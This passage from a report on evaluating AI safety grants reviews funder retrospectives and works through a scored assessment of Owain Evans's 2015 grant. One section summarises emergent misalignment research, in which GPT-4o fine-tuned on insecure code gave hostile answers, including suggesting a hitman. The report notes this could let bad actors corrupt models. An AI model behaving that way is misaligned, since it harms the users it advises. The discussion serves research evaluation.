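| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, though by his own count 11 of the 23 grants (48%) at least met expectations, and they had received 41% of the money. If the six grants he had little information about all succeeded, the rate by number would be 74%. Those six averaged about $48,000, against $30,000 for the others, so the review was generally less informative about larger grants. When he followed up on some grants that had left little trace, he found the grantees had produced work but hadn't published it or had put it somewhere obscure.

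Sempere graded the grants against expectations, mainly by asking whether each had achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable. A modest project that went to plan could therefore get a better grade than an ambitious one that fell short but did more good. People disagreed about what the results implied for hits-based giving. Sempere was a little disappointed but thought the fund might be taking the right amount of risk, while one reader's first reaction was that so many successes meant it was taking too little. Another reader wanted a category for extreme successes because they thought only those grants really mattered. Nobody can settle this from the table, which would look the same if one grant had produced 99% of the benefit.

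Sempere published only two of his individual assessments. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income. He rated the grant more successful than expected but acknowledged that its value depended on whether the videos produced researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly, and he couldn't measure those effects.

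The fund still relied partly on view counts when it gave Miles another $121,575 several years later. Zhang and colleagues cite 100,000 to 200,000 views for a typical video. They also cite researchers' satisfaction with how Miles presented their ideas, which is better evidence than view counts alone.

The other published assessment covered a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow. Sempere doesn't speak Russian and relied largely on the organiser, who said the grant had kept the centre open until 2020, when it became financially independent. He judged that the grant had been as successful as expected.

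Sempere showed the other assessments to some of the fund's managers, and a few found them at least somewhat useful. He did not publish them because a public failing grade could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and some of his grades might be wrong. He noticed that people who had already done similar work tended to do better. That might be useful to a funder, but with 23 grants it could easily be chance, or a sign that experienced people leave more traces online.

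### Evaluating the evaluators

Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, has assessed the funds themselves. *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) examined the Emerging Challenges Fund, which Longview Philanthropy runs, and compared it with the Long-Term Future Fund. The charity had about ten researcher-days for each organisation it evaluated, including planning and internal discussions. It had helped create Longview's fund in 2022 and written the fund's public reports, a conflict of interest that Townsend disclosed at the start.

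Townsend mostly assessed how Longview chooses grants. He read its internal documents and the reasoning behind some of its decisions, and he was impressed by its network of advisers and its attention to what would happen without its money. He saw only one proposal that Longview had considered in depth but not funded, so he learned little about how it turns proposals down.

Townsend could compare one older grant's results with Longview's forecasts of how the grantee would do on certain measures. Public information showed that the grantee had done at least as well as predicted. Longview hadn't fully checked this itself. It told Townsend that it verifies its forecasts only when it renews a grant.

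Checking forecasts only at renewal is likely to make a funder's choices look better than they were, because a grantee that achieved nothing may never apply again, and nobody then checks the forecast for that grant. If half of a funder's 40 grants fail and only the successful grantees apply for renewal, the funder will check 20 forecasts, all for successful grants, and conclude that it is very good at choosing grants.

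Townsend found that the Long-Term Future Fund had more room to improve its processes, but he didn't conclude that its grants did less good. He couldn't establish whether it or the Emerging Challenges Fund would do more with an extra dollar. Many of the Emerging Challenges Fund's grantees would have found money elsewhere, while the Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to support projects that nobody else would. Giving What We Can recommended both and planned to split the money in its own fund equally between them. The equal split was a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it isn't evidence that the two funds are equally good.

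### Paying for results and counting alumni

Retroactive funding would force a donor to grade past work, because the grade determines the payment. An investor might put $50,000 into a safety project, and a donor who later judged the result to be worth $200,000 could buy the credit for that price. If one in four such projects succeeded, the investor would break even. Supporters argue that useful research is easier to recognise afterwards than to predict.

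The method has a serious flaw when projects can do harm. Suppose a project has an even chance of producing 100 units of benefit or 150 units of harm. On average it does 25 units of harm, but the investor gets paid if it goes well and loses only the initial stake if it goes badly. The method also tends to exclude researchers who can't find an investor or support themselves until the result is clear.

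Retroactive payment seems to be rare in AI safety, but regranting can also reward past results. In regranting, a funder gives a well-informed person a budget to give away. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) recommends increasing the budgets of people who make good grants, which requires someone to decide which grants were good.

The results of training programmes are easier to count. Coefficient Giving's letter cites a figure from MATS that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. The funder's chief executive notes in the letter that his wife works for MATS, so neither source is independent.

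The figure is useful because people's jobs are fairly easy to check, but MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants and presumably picks those most likely to succeed in the field. If 60 out of every 100 participants would have ended up in similar jobs anyway, the programme added 20 people, not 80. It may also have made some of the 60 better at their work or helped them start sooner. As with grants, comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed out could help to estimate the programme's effect.

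### Which stages do funders leave out?

Most of these practices cover the early stages of the Payback model.

| Practice | Stages covered |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund scores; Survival and Flourishing Fund valuations | Project selection |
| Coefficient Giving's spending totals | 1, inputs |
| Long-Term Future Fund outcome notes | 3, primary outputs |
| Sempere's review | 3, primary outputs; also the audience for Miles's videos |
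| Townsend's evaluation | Project selection; also one grantee's results |
| MATS alumni figure | 3, newly trained researchers |

No funder here regularly measures whether its grants lead to new policies or products (stage 4) or whether companies and governments change what they do (stage 5). Write-ups include stories about both, but usually because a grantmaker happened to hear of them. Nobody measures stage 6, which in AI safety would be a lower risk of catastrophe.

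Funders also make little use of stage 0, where an assessor asks who had the idea. EA Funds accepts applications from anyone and expects a meaningful share of its best grants to be projects it wouldn't have known to ask for. Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research, according to Manifund, and increasingly helps create organisations it thinks should exist. If both recorded where each idea came from and graded the results later, they could learn which approach works better.

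### Why don't funders do more?

Funders most often cite a lack of staff time as the reason they don't review more past grants. Coefficient Giving calls this the main limit on its impact, and reviewing old grants takes time away from making new ones. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that better public retrospectives would be near the top of their list if they had more time. In 2023 the fund's managers said they were working on some, particularly of grants that paid people to learn new skills, and hoped to involve outside evaluators. In 2026 EA Funds reported that the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million and called it "highly impactful", but gave no grades.

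Critics reply that funders could hire people for this. One critic, whose advocacy group had been turned down by several of these funders, proposed spending about 0.5% of grant money on written criteria for judging applications. Such criteria would also help later evaluators, who need to know what a grant was supposed to achieve. Coefficient Giving expects to commit $1 billion in 2026, and 0.5% of that would be $5 million. A REF case study costs £8,000 by the lower estimate, so $5 million would pay for about 480 of them, roughly twice the number of AI safety grants Coefficient Giving made in 2025.

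Some grantmakers doubt that written criteria would help. One told the critic that cost-effectiveness is so hard to estimate correctly that funders mostly have to rely on their best qualitative judgement. Another feared that advocacy groups would hold hundreds of pointless meetings if funders counted meetings. In response, the critic proposed grading the quality of the meetings too, and letting grantmakers overrule a score if they explain why.

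Confidentiality is harder to solve with money. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023–24 report, 25 grantees who had received a total of $790,251 asked for anonymity, and another 13 who had received $529,819 asked the fund to publish nothing about their grants. Some grantees work on dangerous subjects and have good reason to be discreet. But Zhang, who suspected that others found it annoying to have a public funder, had become somewhat less willing to make anonymous grants.

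A funder can still publish totals without naming anyone, as Sempere did and as the REF does with its sub-profiles. EA Funds plans to publish reports on the Transformative AI Fund, quarterly at first, and to include private grants in their combined figures. It has promised that the reports will cover "impact assessment" but hasn't explained how it will assess impact.

The last reason is that funders may have too little to learn from. Longview makes relatively few grants and compares them case by case, without a formal measure of benefit, and Townsend came to think this might be right for a funder of its size. He also noted that much of the work is new and that experts often disagree about whether a grant did good or harm. But the Long-Term Future Fund has 820 grants to learn from, and if one in 50 was a hit, about 16 were. A REF-style case study of every grant would have cost about a quarter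 of the money the fund gave away, but brief searches like Sempere's would have cost far less and could have picked out the grants that deserved a closer look.

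## What would a Payback assessment of one AI safety grant look like?

In 2015 Owain Evans won a grant to study how AI systems could learn what people value. He had just finished a doctorate at MIT and was working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The money came from the first round of AI safety grants by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank on the risks of powerful technologies. The grant ended in 2018, so its effects have had eight years to appear, and it left more of a public record than most grants of its size.

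### The record, stage by stage

Kumar's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (2016) and the Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values*, an archive entry from 2023, both give the "recommended" amount as $227,212. A recommendation doesn't prove that the institute paid the full amount, but Evans's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) lists $227,000 for 2015 to 2018, shared with Andreas Stuhlmüller of Stanford.

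Two papers credit the grant by its number, 2015-144846, and both also credit other supporters. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) thanks two US military research agencies, ONR and DARPA, and *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) thanks FHI.

| Stage | Documented facts | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0, choice of topic | Evans completed an MIT thesis on inferring preferences in 2015 | Whether the grant changed his plans |
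| Project selection | The institute chose 37 teams from almost 300 proposals | Reviewers' scores and comments |
| 1, inputs | $227,212, plus money from FHI and US agencies | Whose time the grant paid for |
| 2, research | Models of people who plan badly; tests of human oversight in video games | Whether the team used real-world choices, as planned |
| 3, primary outputs | Two papers that name the grant; an online textbook and software | A final report; a full list of papers |
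| Dissemination | Talks at Oxford, Stanford, DeepMind and a major AI conference | Whether anyone in the audience used the work |
| 4, policies and products | A plan to use the textbook at a DARPA summer school | Whether the teaching took place; any policy |
| 5, adoption | None | Whether any AI company used the methods |
| 6, final outcome | None | Any effect on the risk from AI |

The selection figures come from Tegmark's *And the winners are…* (2015). Kumar's account is the most detailed, but it dates from September 2016, about a year into a three-year grant, and the 2023 archive entry repeats the original plan without results. Even dates need checking, since the CV puts Evans's conference talk on the first paper in 2017, while Kumar wrote in 2016 that it had taken place that February.

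The first paper is about inferring people's preferences from their behavior. Most methods assume that people choose what they value most, apart from random slips. Under that assumption, a smoker who wishes to quit but smokes every day would look like someone who values smoking.

Evans and colleagues allowed for false beliefs and for temptation. In their model, a reward that is d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so a person would take $100 today instead. But the same person would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Their program calculated how well each combination of values, beliefs and impatience explained what a person did.

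In one test, a simulated diner went to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once, taking a long route to the cafe that avoided the donuts. Under a model without temptation, these trips imply that the diner prefers donuts. The new model gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the cafe, because the long route suggested an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% judged that the diner preferred the cafe. The researchers count this as agreement, but their margin of error was 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split.

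In the second paper, a person blocked an AI system's disastrous moves in three simple video games until a program could take over. This prevented every disaster in two of the games. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018), a robotics paper, described this work as training AI systems "without a single catastrophe" and didn't mention the third game. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) has the same passage almost word for word, so the two probably share an author and shouldn't count as independent uptake. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) still cites the second paper. A citation count would record three uses but wouldn't show the omitted result or the repeated passage.

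### Replacing the health category

Payback's categories of knowledge, future research, policy and products, and economic benefits fit AI safety research reasonably well, but its fifth category, health, does not. The nearest equivalent to health would be a lower risk of catastrophe, which nobody can measure, so assessors would have to either give every grant a zero or guess.

A workable replacement is safety practice, meaning a change in how developers train, test, release or monitor AI systems, or in how regulators supervise them. Interviews and company documents can show whether such a change happened. This category also covers stage 5, adoption, which has no category in the original framework.

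To avoid counting the same change twice, an assessor would score a new law or written standard under policy. It would score under safety practice only once a regulator enforced it or a company followed it. Practice can change without making anyone safer, so the assessor should note separately how each change might reduce or increase harm.

### Two assessors and three dates

Suppose two assessors score the grant from 0 to 4 using the same definitions. A 0 means no documented effect, 1 a slight or doubtful effect, 2 a clear effect on a few people or projects, 3 a clear effect across a research area or at a major organisation, and 4 an effect that changed a field or an industry.

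The generous assessor counts everything Evans did during the grant, along with later work by him and the people he trained. The sceptical assessor counts only work with a documented link to the grant. No panel has scored this grant, so the scores here are the author's illustration. Each cell gives the generous score first.

| Category | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge production | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 4 / 2 |
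| Future research | 2 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 4 / 2 |
| Policy and products | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Safety practice | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Economic benefits | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

**Knowledge production.** The sceptic gives the two papers a 2 because both appeared at refereed conferences, and sees no reason to raise the score later. The problem the papers addressed is still open. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) calls the assumption that people act almost optimally "a big limitation" of such methods.

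The generous assessor's 3 includes a well-known survey. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would outperform people at various tasks. Evans was a co-author, and the team thanked the Future of Life Institute without saying which grant it meant. But Katja Grace had her own award from the same round, worth $49,310 for the year from September 2015 (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*), and the survey ran in May and June 2016. The survey is better credited to her grant, and a funder that credited both grants would count it twice.

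**Future research.** By 2018 Evans and Stuhlmüller had published their textbook and won another $225,000 from the same institute. The generous assessor gives this a 2, while the sceptic gives it a 1 because a repeat grant shows only that the funder was satisfied, and there is little evidence of who read the textbook. By 2021 William Saunders, the lead author of the video game paper, had written two more safety reports with Evans and Stuhlmüller, so both assessors add a point.

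The generous assessor's score of 4 in 2026 is based mostly on the careers of people Evans mentored. On his website, Evans names 12 researchers he mentored between 2016 and 2018, and at least half now do AI research, at places including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sceptic stays at 2 because only six of the 12 have a documented link to the grant, and nothing shows that the grant decided their later careers. Saunders and Girish Sastry acknowledged the grant in their paper. Kumar names Daniel Filan and John Salvatier for their work on the textbook and its software, and David Krueger and David Abel as partners in unfinished projects.

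**Policy and products.** The generous assessor gives a 1 for the planned DARPA course, since Payback counts training curricula as policy. The sceptic wants to know whether anyone taught it. In 2026 the generous assessor adds a point for Elicit, an AI research assistant. According to the University of Toronto, it came from Ought, a nonprofit lab with Evans on its board. The economic score of 1 is also based on Elicit. The sceptic gives nothing for Elicit because it is so far removed from a grant about inferring human values.

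**Safety practice.** The generous assessor gives a 1 because the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which Evans co-wrote during the grant, may have influenced OpenAI's decision to delay releasing GPT-2. The link from this grant to the report is even more doubtful. So even the generous assessor finds almost no impact in the category that an AI safety donor presumably cares about most.

### Who gets the credit for emergent misalignment?

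By 2026 the two assessors' scores for knowledge differ by two points, largely because of Evans's later work. In 2025 he and his colleagues reported that training a language model to do one narrow thing badly could make it behave badly in general. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) expanded on the finding in *Nature*.

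The researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of the test questions, most of which had nothing to do with code. For example, it advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider a hitman. The original model never gave such answers. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it. They call the effect emergent misalignment.

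Other teams soon followed it up. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but cites a team that did not find it in Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), which Coefficient Giving helped fund, notes that researchers have found several quick ways to undo the damage. It also warns that the effect gives bad actors an easy way to corrupt a model, so the finding could help people cause harm as well as prevent it.

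The generous assessor argues that the 2015 grant helped to establish a researcher who later made an important discovery. This is a fair point, since funders often back young researchers for this reason. The sceptic replies that the discovery came seven years after the grant ended, used a kind of model that didn't exist in 2015, and had little to do with inferring preferences.

Other organisations also have closer claims to the discovery. The *Nature* article lists eight institutions for its nine authors. The training programme MATS presents the original *Emergent Misalignment* paper as the work of its fellow Daniel Tan, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Niels Warncke worked, includes the article by Betley and colleagues on its website. If MATS and the Center each counted the whole discovery as its own impact, a donor who had supported both would count it twice.

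The grant's credit depends heavily on the rule for sharing it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the discovery is worth 100 points, and there was a 20% chance that Evans would have left AI safety without the grant. If nobody would have made the discovery without him, the grant gets 20 points. If he deserves only an equal ninth of the credit, the grant gets about 2. The 20% is a guess, and it may be too high, because Evans had already written a thesis on the subject and had a job at FHI.

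### Would Evans have done the work anyway?

Evans probably had other support. His job title in 2016 was FHI-Amlin Postdoctoral Research Fellow, and Amlin was an insurer that had helped pay for FHI's research. Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* reports that the same round also funded another FHI researcher and a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre. FHI might well have kept him working on the same topic without this grant.

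Open Philanthropy, the round's second funder, looked into this question in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), which reviewed the 37 projects after a year and a half. Its staff thought that eight grants had gone to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, who were somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects anyway. They classed nine others as promising projects that probably wouldn't have happened without the round. They mostly avoided naming projects, to protect reputations, so an outsider can't tell how they classed Evans's.

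The grant, about $76,000 a year, may have mattered more for the people around Evans. Open Philanthropy was surprised at how little many of the projects cost, and remarked that it would expect one graduate student to cost more than $60,000 a year. The grant could have paid for a junior researcher or some part-time help, which a fellowship for Evans might not have covered, but it could hardly have supported all 12 people he mentored.

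Suppose the work was worth 100. The generous assessor thinks it had a 25% chance of happening without the grant, and the sceptic thinks 75%. If the institute had turned Evans down, it could have funded another proposal, which both assessors value at 30.

Generous: 100 − (0.25 × 100 + 30) = 45

Sceptical: 100 − (0.75 × 100 + 30) = −5

The sceptic concludes that the institute should have funded the other proposal, even though both assessors think Evans's research was more than three times as valuable. The quality of the alternatives also matters, and there is some evidence on this. About eight of the funded projects were below the cut-off until Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the round. Its staff judged from these projects' first-year reports that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected, so the next proposal in line was probably decent.

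### What would the REF say?

The REF tests whether an effect outside academic research would have been absent, or significantly smaller, without the underpinning research. It doesn't consider whether another funder would have paid for that research, so the sceptic's main objection no longer applies. But it also excludes most of what earned the grant its points. This table applies the REF 2029 rules to the strongest claims.

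| Claimed effect | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics researchers drew on the video game paper | Not eligible | The effect is on academic research |
| Students learned from the textbook | Possible | Oxford would need evidence of use since August 2020 |
| The press covered the survey | Not eligible | The 2017 coverage came too early |
| OpenAI delayed GPT-2 | Not eligible | It happened in 2019, and the 2018 report was separate research |
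| Companies train models differently because of emergent misalignment | Fails for this grant | Later research would have underpinned the change |

Oxford therefore couldn't build a convincing case study from this grant, and if it tried, the panel might well leave the case unclassified. This matches the sceptic's scores of zero for policy, safety practice and economic benefits. But a funder who used only the REF test couldn't distinguish this grant from one that had produced no papers and trained nobody.

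The REF would also treat emergent misalignment oddly. If a company changed its training because of the finding, the research would easily pass the contribution test. But the only British university listed on the paper is University College London, and Tan, the author from there, was a doctoral student. Departments can't submit research done solely by students, so perhaps no university could claim it.

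There is also no clear evidence yet that any company has made such a change. According to Nature Asia's summary of the article, developers still need ways to prevent the problem. If a developer adopted a safeguard in 2027 because of the finding, the generous assessor would raise the safety practice score to 3, and the sceptic would leave it at 0.

### How long would it take?

A proper assessment of this grant might take about 50 hours, estimated from the steps involved.

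| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Reading the grant record and the papers | 8 |
| Tracing citations, later projects and careers | 8 |
| Five interviews, with preparation and notes | 15 |
| Writing the account and checking it with Evans | 13 |
| Scoring and discussion by two assessors | 6 |
| Total | 50 |

At $100 an hour, that comes to $5,000, which is 2.2% of the grant and roughly half the lower cost estimate for a REF case study. Updating the scores later might take another 10 to 15 hours, mostly to look for new effects.

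The interviews are the most expensive step, but they could settle questions that the documents can't. Evans could say what he would have worked on without the grant, and Stuhlmüller whether the summer school used the textbook. Saunders could say whether he came to Oxford because of the grant. Someone at the Future of Life Institute could look up the reviewers' comments and the next proposal on the list. The fifth interview should be with a safety researcher at an AI company whom Evans didn't suggest, to ask whether anyone there has ever used the work.
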